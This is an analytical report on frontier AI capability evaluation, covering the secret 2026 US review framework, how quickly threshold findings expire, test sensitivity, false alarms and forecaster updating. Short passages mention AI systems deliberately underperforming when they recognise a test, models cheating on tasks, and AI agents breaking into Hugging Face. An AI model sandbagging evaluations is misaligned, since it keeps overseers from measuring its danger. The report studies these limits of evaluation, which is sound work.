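Whoever chooses an indicator must also decide who may see it, and this became a public dispute in the United States in 2026. Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June, directs agencies to create a classified process for assessing the cyber capabilities of AI models and to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. The order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing.

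The White House finished the framework by early August and reviewed it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others. The administration had no plans to publish it, according to Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classified the tests and the threshold but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that this did not oblige the administration to "broadcast" the details. The framework was still secret in September. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, does not clearly define either term, and excludes open models.

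Keeping some details of the tests secret makes sense. Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that detailed hacking tests could give attackers a guide to evaluating and improving their own systems. In biology, a good test concentrates on the hardest parts of making a weapon, so publishing its tasks would reveal which parts those are. It is also harder to train a model on secret questions. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* argues that the government may learn things from these reviews that it could use in its own cyber operations and would want to keep private anyway.

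These arguments apply mainly to the content of the tests, but the White House has withheld much more. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the public and much of the industry did not know which models the framework covered, what the thresholds were or who the trusted partners were. A developer outside the discussions can't easily tell whether its next model will qualify for review. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the White House to publish the framework, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

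A secret threshold does little to prevent gaming, because the order lets officials share their assessments with developers, who have the most reason to game them. Officials could also raise a classified threshold and pass a model that would have exceeded the old one, without any outsider knowing. Anthropic publishes its policy, so outsiders could see that it revised its threshold for automated research in 2026.

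*Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) suggests a compromise that American export controls have used for decades. The government published technical limits, such as encryption key length, so that companies knew their obligations, but kept its assessment methods classified. For AI, it could publish the level of automated hacking ability that triggers a review and keep the tests secret. The comparison is imperfect because key length is easy to measure, while hacking ability has no agreed unit. Even so, a plain description, such as finding and exploiting unknown flaws without human help, would let most developers judge whether their model was close.

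Precursors need a slightly different rule, because some are harmless and others are nearly as sensitive as the dangerous capability itself. Apollo Research recommends that government institutes protect information about a capability more strictly the closer it is to the red line. Cremer and Whittlestone want early warnings to give the public time to debate what is coming, but recognise that a good map of milestones could help developers reach them sooner.

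The results of reviews can also stay secret, because neither the government nor the companies have to publish them or even say that a review took place, according to CBS News. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that the public should not have to accept AI's high-stakes outputs purely on trust in institutions. A short notice stating that the government had tested a model, and whether the model exceeded the threshold, would reveal very little to an attacker and would give outsiders a dated record to compare with the model's later behavior.

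## How quickly an assessment goes out of date

A horizon-scanning report describes AI as it stood on the coverage date, but people keep using it until the next one appears. Supporters of annual, event-based and continuous review disagree largely about how long a report stays accurate, which depends on how old its evidence gets and how much has to change before a finding becomes wrong.

### The age of the evidence

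On the day a report comes out, its evidence, dated from the last day it covers, is already as old as the publication lag L. By the time a new report replaces it, one cadence C later, the evidence is L + C old. Someone who opens the current report on a random day therefore finds evidence that is L + C/2 old on average. The average detection delay, measured from an event to the release of the report that covers it, is also L + C/2.

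The average age of an assessment's evidence is the time taken to write each edition plus half the interval between editions, so writing one month faster lowers the average as much as shortening the interval by two months. The International AI Safety Report takes two months to write and is published every twelve months, so its evidence is eight months old on average. Writing each edition in one month would lower that average to seven months, as would keeping the two-month writing time and publishing every ten months.

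Two months is quick for a large review. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 medical reviews indexed from 2009 to 2011 and found a median of 8.0 months between the last literature search and publication. The longest gap was almost four years.

Some of the evidence is also older than the coverage date suggests, because a panel can only use completed tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one model's time horizon usually takes at least one to two weeks. The roughly 1,000 test runs could in theory take a day, but the software breaks, tasks need repair, and people have to check whether the model cheated. METR also skips some models, and in mid-2026 it had no time horizon for three recent ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

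### How far AI moves in that time

In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. METR has revised this figure before. At that rate, the time horizon grows by a factor of 2^(m/3.6) in m months, or about 1.8-fold in three months, 3.2-fold in six and 10-fold in twelve. The table applies the same formula to the age of the evidence in two of the reviews.

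| Review | Average age of evidence | Growth by then | Greatest age | Growth by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, if three months apart | 2.5 months | 1.6-fold | 4 months | 2.2-fold |
| Anthropic's Risk Reports, if six months apart | 4 months | 2.2-fold | 7 months | 3.8-fold |
| International AI Safety Report | 8 months | 4.7-fold | 14 months | 15-fold |

A tenfold longer time horizon doesn't mean ten times the danger. METR's tasks are self-contained, have results a computer can check, and come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, but the time horizons themselves were very different, and it expects them to range over several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. We can't use the software figure to work out when AI will be able to guide a novice through a difficult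 laboratory procedure.

Equal multiples of task length can also represent unequal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Moving from three-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than moving from 30-minute to five-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. An assessment written while AI was progressing from two-minute to 30-minute tasks would have looked out of date sooner than it really was.

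The rate at which AI is improving is also known more accurately than its current level. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler recalculated METR's results after allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a plausible systematic error in those completion times could shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At METR's estimated growth rate, time horizons take more than four months to grow by that factor. Reviewers could therefore know quite accurately how fast AI was improving and still misjudge by months when it would reach a given level.

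AI may be improving more slowly at tasks whose results are hard to check. The research group Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can verify answers and developers can train models on the result. METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement, such as designing new tests of AI. METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hacking is much more like programming and mathematics, since an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. A finding about hacking therefore probably goes out of date faster than one about choosing a research direction.

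### Do real tasks show the same growth?

Figures from inside AI companies offer a check on METR's rate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents succeed at the company's own research tasks. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. It also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

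Agents succeeded more often on the longer tasks in October than they had in March on tasks half as long. The length of task they could complete at a 23% success rate therefore more than doubled in seven months. If success keeps falling with length as it does between these two groups of tasks, the increase was roughly fourfold, about what METR's doubling time would give. The fourfold estimate is a rough extrapolation beyond the tasks that OpenAI reported.

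In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam reads the companies' data very differently. Naam puts the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time at about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Estimates derived from benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as high, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while a specialist who knows the work may be up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold correction would leave a three- or fourfold gap.

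A constant gap between test and real-world performance would not make assessments last longer. If AI always managed tasks one-tenth as long in real work as in tests, its real time horizon would still double every 3.6 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening. The evidence is that the 80% figure at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If Naam is right, a finding that depends on reliable performance stays valid for longer than METR's rate implies. That is somewhat reassuring about AI replacing researchers, but less so about attackers who can fail several times and still succeed.

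### How long a finding below a threshold lasts

Growth matters to a reviewer mainly because it can take AI past a threshold. Suppose a panel sets its threshold at a time horizon of 100 hours on hacking tasks, and the best model reaches 25 hours. The model is two doublings below the threshold, so at METR's rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, the finding that AI is below the threshold holds for 7.2 months from the coverage date. In general, the finding holds for d × log₂(M), where d is the doubling time and M, the margin, is the threshold divided by the measured level.

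The safety margin has to last until the next report comes out. For an annual report with a two-month lag, that is 14 months, which requires a margin of about a factor of 15. If the measured level might be too low by a factor of 2.3, the margin has to be about 34. A six-monthly report with a one-month lag needs a margin of 3.8, or about nine with the same allowance for error. The EU Code of Practice tells companies to allow a safety margin, and the size they need depends heavily on how soon they will assess again.

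This calculation covers only capability. If a company adds or removes a safeguard against misuse, the danger changes even though the model's time horizon does not. The calculation also depends on a test that is reliable near the threshold. Before its November update, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks, so a panel could not have relied on them to tell 25 hours from 100.

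### When the tests fall behind

In *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model what happens when tests are weak or missing at the level of danger AI has reached. They rank all tests on a single scale, y, by the severity of the danger each can detect. The *test sensitivity* r(y) is the rate at which tests at severity y detect a system that is that dangerous. It is high where evaluators have many good tests and zero where they have none. Evaluators estimate the level of danger AI has reached as the highest severity at which any test is positive.

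Let D be the system's true level of danger. The model assumes that every test for a severity above D comes out negative, so it contains no false alarms. The estimate can then be at or below some level x only if every test between x and D misses. The probability of that is

F(x) = exp(−∫ r(u) du), integrating from x to D.

If sensitivity has the same value k everywhere, this becomes exp(−k(D − x)). The *bias* is the average estimate minus the true level. It is negative because tests can give false negatives but no false positives, and its size approaches 1/k as the system becomes more dangerous. The probability that evaluators have detected that the system crossed a threshold T is 1 − exp(−k(D − T)).

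If a system's true level is 6 on a scale from 0 to 10 and the threshold is 5, tests with k = 2 have an 86% chance of having revealed the crossing, and the average estimate is 5.5. With k = 0.5, the chance falls to 39% and the average estimate to 4.1. Evaluators using the weaker tests would usually report that the system was below the threshold when it had already passed it.

Bova and colleagues also calculate the detection delay for two sets of tests, one four times as sensitive as the other. If danger rises by one point per time step, the average delay is half a step with the better tests and 1.5 steps with the weaker ones. These averages leave out crossings that evaluators never detect, which make up just under 10% of all crossings with the weaker tests.

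These delays come on top of the wait for a report. If a step lasted four months, the better tests would reveal a crossing after two months on average and the weaker ones after six. A body that replaced the weaker tests with the better ones could therefore save four months, nearly as much as the four and a half it would save by moving from annual to quarterly reports with the same lag.

The results get much worse if tests become scarce as the danger rises. In one case, the threshold stays at level 5 but the sensitivity drops to 0.1 above level 6, perhaps because nobody had the resources to build tests for more severe dangers. The chance that the tests still haven't detected the crossing when the system reaches level 10 rises to about 40% with the weaker tests and 10% with the better ones. If the threshold is instead above level 6, the chance is over 80% with either set.

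The opposite approach, with nearly all the testing above level 6, also does badly. Evaluators greatly underestimate the danger until the system reaches that level, and then notice that it has crossed the threshold about one step later than they would with good tests at every level. They also see no trend indicating that the threshold is near, so they may cut spending on tests just before they need them.

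Bova and colleagues conclude that a fixed budget should fund both tests near the level AI seems to have reached and tests for more severe dangers. Evaluators who concentrate on the current level have to guess the next system's level from past estimates that were already too low, so their errors accumulate. Those who concentrate on a distant threshold lose track of AI's progress towards it. Starting late makes both problems worse, because evaluators must build more tests in less time and know less about what they should test for.

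One of their simulations shows how frequent reports can mislead. Competition between companies causes investment in new tests to fall quickly, but the tests they funded early keep working for a while, and the bias even shrinks. Then AI becomes too capable for those tests to measure, and a large bias appears just past the threshold. A body that published every month during this period could report steady, reassuring results until the end, because its results would be only as current as its hardest useful test.

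To catch this, Bova and colleagues suggest adding new tests at or near the threshold even when progress looks slow and consistent. Evaluators would write down beforehand what results they expect if their current estimate is right and if it is too low. A surprising result would show that the earlier assessment was out of date or had been wrong from the start.

The model shows how delays behave, but not how long they are in practice. Bova and colleagues looked at published evaluations by METR and Apollo Research and found it hard to infer test sensitivities from them. Real dangers don't fit neatly on one scale, real tests produce false alarms, and an AI system that recognises a test may deliberately do badly, which would make the underestimate larger.

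### How medical reviews age

In 2007 Shojania and colleagues published a survival analysis of 100 systematic reviews in medicine, which measured how long each one lasted before it showed signs of being out of date. According to *PROTOCOL*, the plan for a study of publication times, 7% of the reviews already showed such signs when they were published, and 11% showed them within two years of the end of their literature search.

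Most reviews therefore lasted at least two years, but the time varied widely between subjects. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median life of just under three years for reviews in fields with many publications. It also describes a review of animal research on nerve pain whose team searched again after three years and found 11,000 new publications to screen.

Even many new papers may not change a review's conclusion. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed reviews that Cochrane published in 2010. By June 2017, 204 of those with a combined analysis of the main outcome had been updated. The conclusion changed in eight of the 204, and in 111 the update added no new trials to the combined analysis. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* reports that 3% to 9% of Cochrane updates change the results and conclusions,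 and suggests that updating every two years may not suit every review. These figures cover only reviews that teams chose to update, so they may not hold for the rest.

If most updates change nothing, a quick check beforehand can save a lot of work. Ahmadzai, Newberry and colleagues tried a system for judging which of 24 reviews for a US health agency were likely to need an update (*A surveillance system to assess the need for updating systematic reviews*, 2013). A panel on AI could check each chapter in a similar way before deciding which to rewrite.

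The medical figures are too optimistic for statements about the best current AI, because companies keep replacing the systems that a review describes. The figures are a better guide for findings that don't depend on a particular model, such as whether a training method tends to produce deceptive behaviour.

### Which findings expire and which last

Anthropic reports that by early 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer use those tests to argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing them did not show that the risk was high either, so Anthropic supported an extensive wet-lab trial, in which people do practical laboratory work. The results were still ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

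A late result loses more of its value if it found no danger. If people using the older model had done far better than people without it, the trial would still be evidence of danger from newer models, which are probably at least as capable, but a trial in which the older model made no difference would reveal little about its successors. Bova and colleagues assume the same asymmetry in their model, where the estimate is a lower bound on danger and never falls as AI improves. They leave an upper bound, a level of danger that a system cannot yet reach, to future work. But a company that releases a model because it can't help build a weapon is relying on an upper bound, which goes out of date as AI improves.

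The findings that go out of date fastest are those that a system cannot do something it is already close to doing. At the rate of progress METR reports, such findings in hacking and programming last months. Model rankings and scores on particular tests also change with each release, and a finding that a safeguard works can stop being true as soon as someone discovers a way around it.

A finding that something has happened lasts much longer. For example, later models cannot change the fact that AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026. Explanations of how a harm could occur also tend to last, as do findings that AI is very far below a threshold. Findings about dangers that require slow physical work may last longer too, though the biology tests show that one part of such a danger can change quickly.

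An annual report mixes findings of all these kinds. Bengio's team partly separated them in 2025, when it published the Key Updates because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report. A review could go further by printing an expected expiry date beside each finding that AI is below a threshold. If the best system needed one more doubling to reach the threshold, the finding would expire 3.6 months after the coverage date. If the report took two months to publish, readers could rely on the finding for about seven weeks.

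## Whether frequent review makes judgements less stable

If a finding about AI hacking ability stays accurate for only a few months, reviewers have to replace it often, and each time they may change their minds for a bad reason. Officials would soon stop listening to a panel that raised an alarm in March, withdrew it in April and raised it again in June, even if the June alarm was right.

A published judgement can change because AI has changed, for example when a company releases a stronger model. It can also change by luck, as the volunteers' success rate could in the cyberattack example, or because the reviewers changed the panel, the wording of a question or the method of measurement. Governments need to respond to changes in AI, but they can't tell from a headline figure which of these causes moved it.

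### How false alarms add up

Suppose that a test has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time evaluators run it, and that the errors are independent. The chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is then 1 − 0.95^n, which is 5% for one test a year, 19% for four and 46% for twelve. A panel that tested monthly and announced a threshold crossing after any positive result would have almost an even chance of a false announcement in a year with no real crossing.

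The panel can avoid most false alarms by waiting for two positives in a row. The chance that any two given tests are both false positives is 0.05², or 0.25%, and twelve monthly tests contain eleven neighbouring pairs. Allowing for the overlap between pairs, the chance of a false alarm falls to about 2.6% a year, compared with 5% for a single annual test.

Waiting for confirmation also delays real alarms, but not by much. Suppose each test detects a real crossing 80% of the time. With monthly tests, the first test comes half a month after the crossing on average. Getting two positives in a row takes an expected (1 + 0.8)/0.8², or about 2.8, tests, which adds another 1.8 months and brings the average delay to 2.3 months. With a single annual test and no confirmation, the average wait for the first test is six months, and the chance of missing the crossing adds three more, for an average delay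 of nine months. The publication lag adds to both delays.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Chance of a false alarm in a year | Average delay for a real crossing |
|---|---|---|
| One test a year, one positive | 5% | 9 months |
| Four tests a year, one positive | 19% | 2.3 months |
| Twelve tests a year, one positive | 46% | 0.8 months |
| Twelve tests a year, two positives in a row | 2.6% | 2.3 months |

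Quarterly testing without confirmation gives warning as quickly as monthly testing with it, but is about seven times as likely to produce a false alarm. A panel can therefore review often and keep its judgements stable if it requires more evidence before raising an alarm and can pay for the extra tests.

This calculation is weak because it assumes that errors are independent from month to month. If a badly designed task makes a model look more capable than it is, it will probably do so again next month. Suppose the false-positive rate is still 5% per test overall, but one false positive raises the chance of another in the following month to 50%. Requiring two positives in a row then gives a false alarm in about 14% of years instead of 2.6%. If the errors were perfectly correlated, twelve tests would provide no more information than one.

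Misses can be correlated too. A model that recognises a test and deliberately does badly may do so every month, so the panel could wait indefinitely for its first positive result. Confirmation is most useful when the second test differs from the first, with new tasks, new volunteers or another evaluator, but this takes longer than repeating the same test.

### Repeated looks at growing data

A related problem is that repeatedly checking a growing body of data raises the chance of a false positive. An evaluator might find the results of 40 break-ins inconclusive, recruit more volunteers and check the running total after each batch. In 1969 Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated how much such checking raises that chance.

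Statistics in Seattle's *Weekend at Bernoulli's* (2014) reproduces part of their work by simulation. A computer tosses a fair coin and, after every toss, tests at the 5% level whether the coin is biased. It stops as soon as a test indicates bias. It wrongly finds the coin biased about 6% of the time with a maximum of 10 tosses, 17% with 50 and 26% with 150. With no maximum, it would be certain to make this mistake eventually.

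McPherson published a two-page version for doctors in 1974. Gluud and Thorlund (2025), in *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, credit it with making the problem widely understood. Ten looks at accumulating trial data raise a 5% chance of a false positive to nearly 20%. Ten independent tests would raise it to 40%, but each look reuses most of the data from the one before. To keep the overall chance at 5%, researchers who plan ten looks should test at the 1.07% level each time. McPherson also told researchers to fix the number and timing of the looks in advance.

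Most trial statisticians now favour rules that require very strong evidence at the early looks and less towards the end, so only a large effect can stop a trial early. *Continuous Monitoring via Repeated Significance* (Bax, Sarkar and Shtoff, 2024) describes a different approach, used for online experiments at Yahoo. It requires a significant result at several looks, which allows a looser standard at each, much as the panel above could tolerate a 5% error rate because it needed two positives.

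Medical researchers disagree about whether living reviews need the same correction. Gluud and Thorlund think they do, and Thorlund helped develop a method for it. In 2017 a Cochrane expert panel advised against using that method in Cochrane reviews, though Cochrane has since softened this advice slightly in its handbook. A trial statistician has to decide whether to stop the trial, while reviewers can report an estimate and its uncertainty. A panel on AI is closer to the trial statistician if crossing a threshold commits a government or company to act.

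Factories have made the same trade-off between false alarms and delay since the 1920s, when Walter Shewhart of Bell Laboratories devised the control chart. A worker measures a product at regular intervals, plots the results and investigates any point outside set limits. If the measurements vary normally and the limits are three standard deviations from the mean, about one point in 370 is a false alarm. But if the true mean moves by one standard deviation, detecting the change takes 44 points on average, or nearly four years for a monthly indicator. Limits of two standard deviations cut the delay to about six points but raise the rate of false alarms to one in 22.

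A cumulative-sum chart can improve both figures. It adds up small deviations in the same direction, so a lasting shift shows even when no single point is unusual. With common settings, it gives a false alarm about once in 465 points and detects the same shift after about ten. Reviewers of AI couldn't use either chart unchanged, because their indicators rarely have a stable mean. They would have to plot departures from the expected trend and revise the chart whenever they revised the trend.

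### Do people overreact when they look often?

Even with perfect tests, people have to interpret the results. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) gives a way to check whether someone changes their mind too much without knowing what they ought to believe. Let π be the probability that someone assigns to an event. *Uncertainty* is π(1 − π), which is greatest at 50%, and *movement* is the sum of the squared changes in π. If people update correctly by Bayes' rule, their average movement equals their average reduction in uncertainty. Someone who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer should therefore average a total movement of 0.25.

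That total doesn't depend on how often forecasters review their judgements, provided they update correctly. Monthly reviews split the same movement into smaller changes than annual reviews do, so frequent review need not make judgements less stable.

But random errors in the stated probabilities make judgements less stable when reviews are more frequent. Augenblick and Rabin note that if each stated probability contains a random error with standard deviation σ, each report adds about 2σ² of unjustified movement. With an error of five percentage points, twelve monthly reports add 0.06 in a year, which is 24% of the movement that the facts justify for someone who started at 50%, compared with 2% for one annual report.

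They applied their test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteers gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The probabilities moved 20% more than the reduction in uncertainty justified. People whose estimates moved too much in the first half of a year tended to have the same problem in the second half, so excess movement seems to be partly a personal trait. Prices on Betfair, a betting exchange, moved only about 5% too much, or 1% without very small trades, which suggests that combining many people's judgements removes much of the excess.

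The test needs a lot of data. A panel whose estimate started at 50% could swing by 30 percentage points about 20 times before its record alone gave 95% confidence that it was updating incorrectly. So a year of monthly reports with swings of that size would not be enough to show that a particular panel was overreacting.

One likely cause of excess movement is forgetting. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters who received 20 signals, each right 75% of the time. When the forecasters gave their previous beliefs only three-quarters of the proper weight at each step, their beliefs moved about 2.4 times as much as they should have. The excess grows without limit as the number of updates increases, because each update discards a little more of what the forecaster knew. A monthly panel runs this risk if it starts each report from scratch, using only that month's news.

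Frequent reviewers also tend to see weaker evidence each time. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) found that people overreact to weak signals and underreact to strong ones, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. A monthly panel may therefore overreact to a single test result, while an annual panel may change its judgement too little when it considers a year of results together.

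Other evidence favours frequent updating. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who answered up to 481 questions in a tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Questions stayed open for a median of 81 days, and people could update their forecasts whenever they liked. The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Always answering 50% earns 0.5.

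People who updated often and in small steps forecast most accurately. The statistical model predicted a score of 0.33 (lower is better) for an otherwise average forecaster who made 2.8 forecasts per question, and 0.39 for one who made 1.1. The size of the updates mattered about as much, with a predicted score of 0.33 for people who typically changed their forecasts by 10 points and 0.39 for those who changed them by 31. The frequent updaters' first forecasts were no better than other people's, but they gained an advantage as new information came in. Those who made small updates were already more accurate at the start, so they had less to correct.

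An experiment within the tournament helps to separate the effects of good habits from those of talent. The organisers randomly assigned about half the forecasters to an hour of training in base rates, combining evidence and updating. Some of the researchers write in Scientific American that the trained group then updated more often and in smaller steps than the control group. The training improved accuracy by 8–10%, but it covered more than updating, so the gain may not come from updating alone.

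Atanasov and colleagues also simulated what would have happened if everyone had made larger or smaller updates. Increasing them by 20–30% would have improved the final forecasts by just 0.3%. This is compatible with the 20% excess that Augenblick and Rabin found in data from the same forecasting project. They measured every change along the way, while the simulation scored only the final forecasts, which can be sensible even if the earlier estimates moved up and down too much.

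For a panel, however, the zigzags matter, because officials may act on any of its reports. The forecasters also chose when to update, presumably often because they had learned something. A monthly panel has to publish even when it has learned nothing, and the study doesn't show that forced updates help. A schedule could also fill reports with restated forecasts, and people who re-entered the same forecast more often were slightly less accurate.

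A long run of revisions in one direction can be reasonable, even if it looks like poor judgement. Suppose a panel gives a 10% chance that a dangerous capability will appear this year. Each month that it doesn't appear, the probability should fall a little, reaching zero at the end of December. The panel can therefore expect to revise downwards in most months, because the chance of a large rise if the capability appears balances the many small falls. Counting how many revisions go the same way is not enough to show that the panel's judgement is poor.

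### What repeated expert surveys show

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI gives the best-known example of a sudden change in expert opinion. It asks AI researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2061 in the 2016 survey, by 2060 in the 2022 survey, and by 2047 in the 2023 survey.

The researchers had good reason to change their minds, since OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the last two surveys. But the pool of respondents also changed, from 738 people recruited from two conferences in 2022 to 2,778 from six publication venues in 2023. Without the answers of people who took part both times, nobody can tell how much of the 13-year shift came from people changing their minds.

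Wording makes an even bigger difference. The 2023 survey also asked some researchers when AI would be able to automate every occupation, which sounds like much the same event. The combined forecast was 2116, or 69 years later. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the method of analysis can also change the forecast. Each respondent gives only three pairs of years and probabilities, so analysts have to choose how to fit a curve to each person's answers and how to combine the curves.

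The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid the first problem by returning to the same people. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys AI experts and "superforecasters", who have unusually good forecasting records, every month. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in their forecasts. Changing the members of such a panel could therefore move its average forecast considerably even if nobody changed their mind.

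*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the forecasts that 264 experts and superforecasters gave in the institute's first survey with those they gave nine months later, in spring 2026. Both times they forecast how important AI will be by 2040, on a scale of technologies that puts electricity at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About 74% of participants stayed within one level of their first forecast, while 15% rose by more than one level and 11% fell by more than one.

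Opinion on this broad question was thus fairly stable over nine months of rapid change in AI, and the large individual changes mostly cancelled out. A narrower forecast in the same survey went out of date much faster. The median expert expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would complete tasks of 3.4 hours with 80% reliability, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos. If experts raised that forecast in a later survey, they would be responding to new facts.

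LEAP has also had trouble with wording. Participants predicted what share of the panel would later say that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert's answer was 23%. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) records that it corrected the report after critics pointed out the difference. A reader who compared the misreported figure with a true probability in a later survey would see a trend where there was none.

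Tracking named individuals avoids changes of panel, but their forecasts still swing. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) plots forecasts of when AI will be able to do most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. In 2023 and 2024, most of the forecasters moved their dates earlier, and in 2025 they moved them later. Everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved their dates earlier again. The collection is small and combines different definitions, so it is weak evidence of overreaction. Regular updates don't always produce such swings. The AI Futures Project plans to revise its forecasts regularly, and in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) it moved its dates only slightly earlier after improving its model and evidence.

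### How much of METR's estimate was revision?

METR's estimate of how long time horizons take to double fell from about seven months in March 2025, when Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure, to 3.6 months by November 2026. The estimates below show that the history is more complicated than a doubling in the pace of AI progress between those dates.

| Tasks and models used | Doubling time since 2019 | Since 2023 | Since 2024 |
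|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, models to November 2025 | 196 days | 165 days | 109 days |
| Revised tasks, January 2026 | 196 days | 131 days | 89 days |
| Revised tasks with new models, February 2026 | 183 days | 123 days | not comparable |

The choice of starting year explains much of the apparent change. On the original tasks, METR's doubling time for models since 2024 was already 109 days, or 3.6 months. The acceleration therefore appears in the old data, and at least part of it had happened before the first estimate was a year old. Fitting a single trend from 2019 obscured it by averaging in slower years.

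The January revision made recent progress look faster still. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the test grew from 170 tasks to 228, and that the number of tasks taking people at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. On the new set, the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%. These changes made the trend steeper, so the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same or nearly the same. METR thinks the new tasks are probably of a slightly different kind, and calls them an improvement overall.

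A revision of this size matters to anyone setting an expiry date. If a system is two doublings below a threshold, the finding that it is below stays valid for 330 days at the old rate and 262 at the new one. The revision would shorten that period by almost ten weeks without any change in AI.

New models then lowered the estimate further. In February 2026 the AGI Progress Journal (2026), a personal blog, reported that METR's doubling time since 2023 had fallen by 43 days, from 165 to 123. But the 165-day figure came from the original tasks, so the January revision accounts for about 35 of those days. Only about eight came from the new models METR added afterwards, and treating the whole fall as AI progress would overstate their effect by a factor of about five.

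Other evidence supports a real acceleration, at least for tasks that computers can check. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three of its four measures of AI capability, and had too little early data on the fourth to detect a change reliably. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that in METR's autumn study, Anthropic's own index of test results showed progress 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. However, Naam's figures for real work at OpenAI are evidence against an acceleration.

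The halving from seven months to 3.6 therefore seems to be mostly a real acceleration on checkable tasks, which averaging over a longer period had obscured. Revising the tasks added about a fifth to the apparent acceleration for models since 2023. We can't calculate an exact split for the whole period because METR switched to harder tasks again for its November estimate.

The Anthropic study also shows how a slow review can hide instability. According to Infobae, METR's view of what might hold back further progress changed several times between 12 August and 29 October, and METR had little confidence in its final conclusion. A team that published every fortnight would have made those changes in public. Readers of the final report saw only the last judgement, though METR told them that its view had kept changing.

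### Credit ratings and the price of stability

Credit-rating agencies have chosen stability over speed. They grade how likely a company or government is to default on its debts, and many investors are allowed to hold only bonds above a certain grade. A downgrade that is soon reversed could force these investors to sell bonds and buy them back needlessly. Agencies such as Moody's therefore rate "through the cycle", trying to ignore temporary ups and downs and changing a grade only when they expect the change to last.

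The economists Edward Altman and Herbert Rijken compared agency ratings with ratings predicted from companies' accounts. In 2004 they reported that agencies changed a rating only after the gap between the two passed a certain size, and then closed only part of it, so one downgrade tended to follow another. They later estimated that, for an investor looking one year ahead, this approach delayed downgrades by a little over half a year and upgrades by somewhat longer.

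The best-known failure was the rating of Enron, an American energy company that concealed its debts. The major credit rating agencies still judged it a safe enough investment four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Fraud made Enron hard to rate, but its share price had been falling for months.

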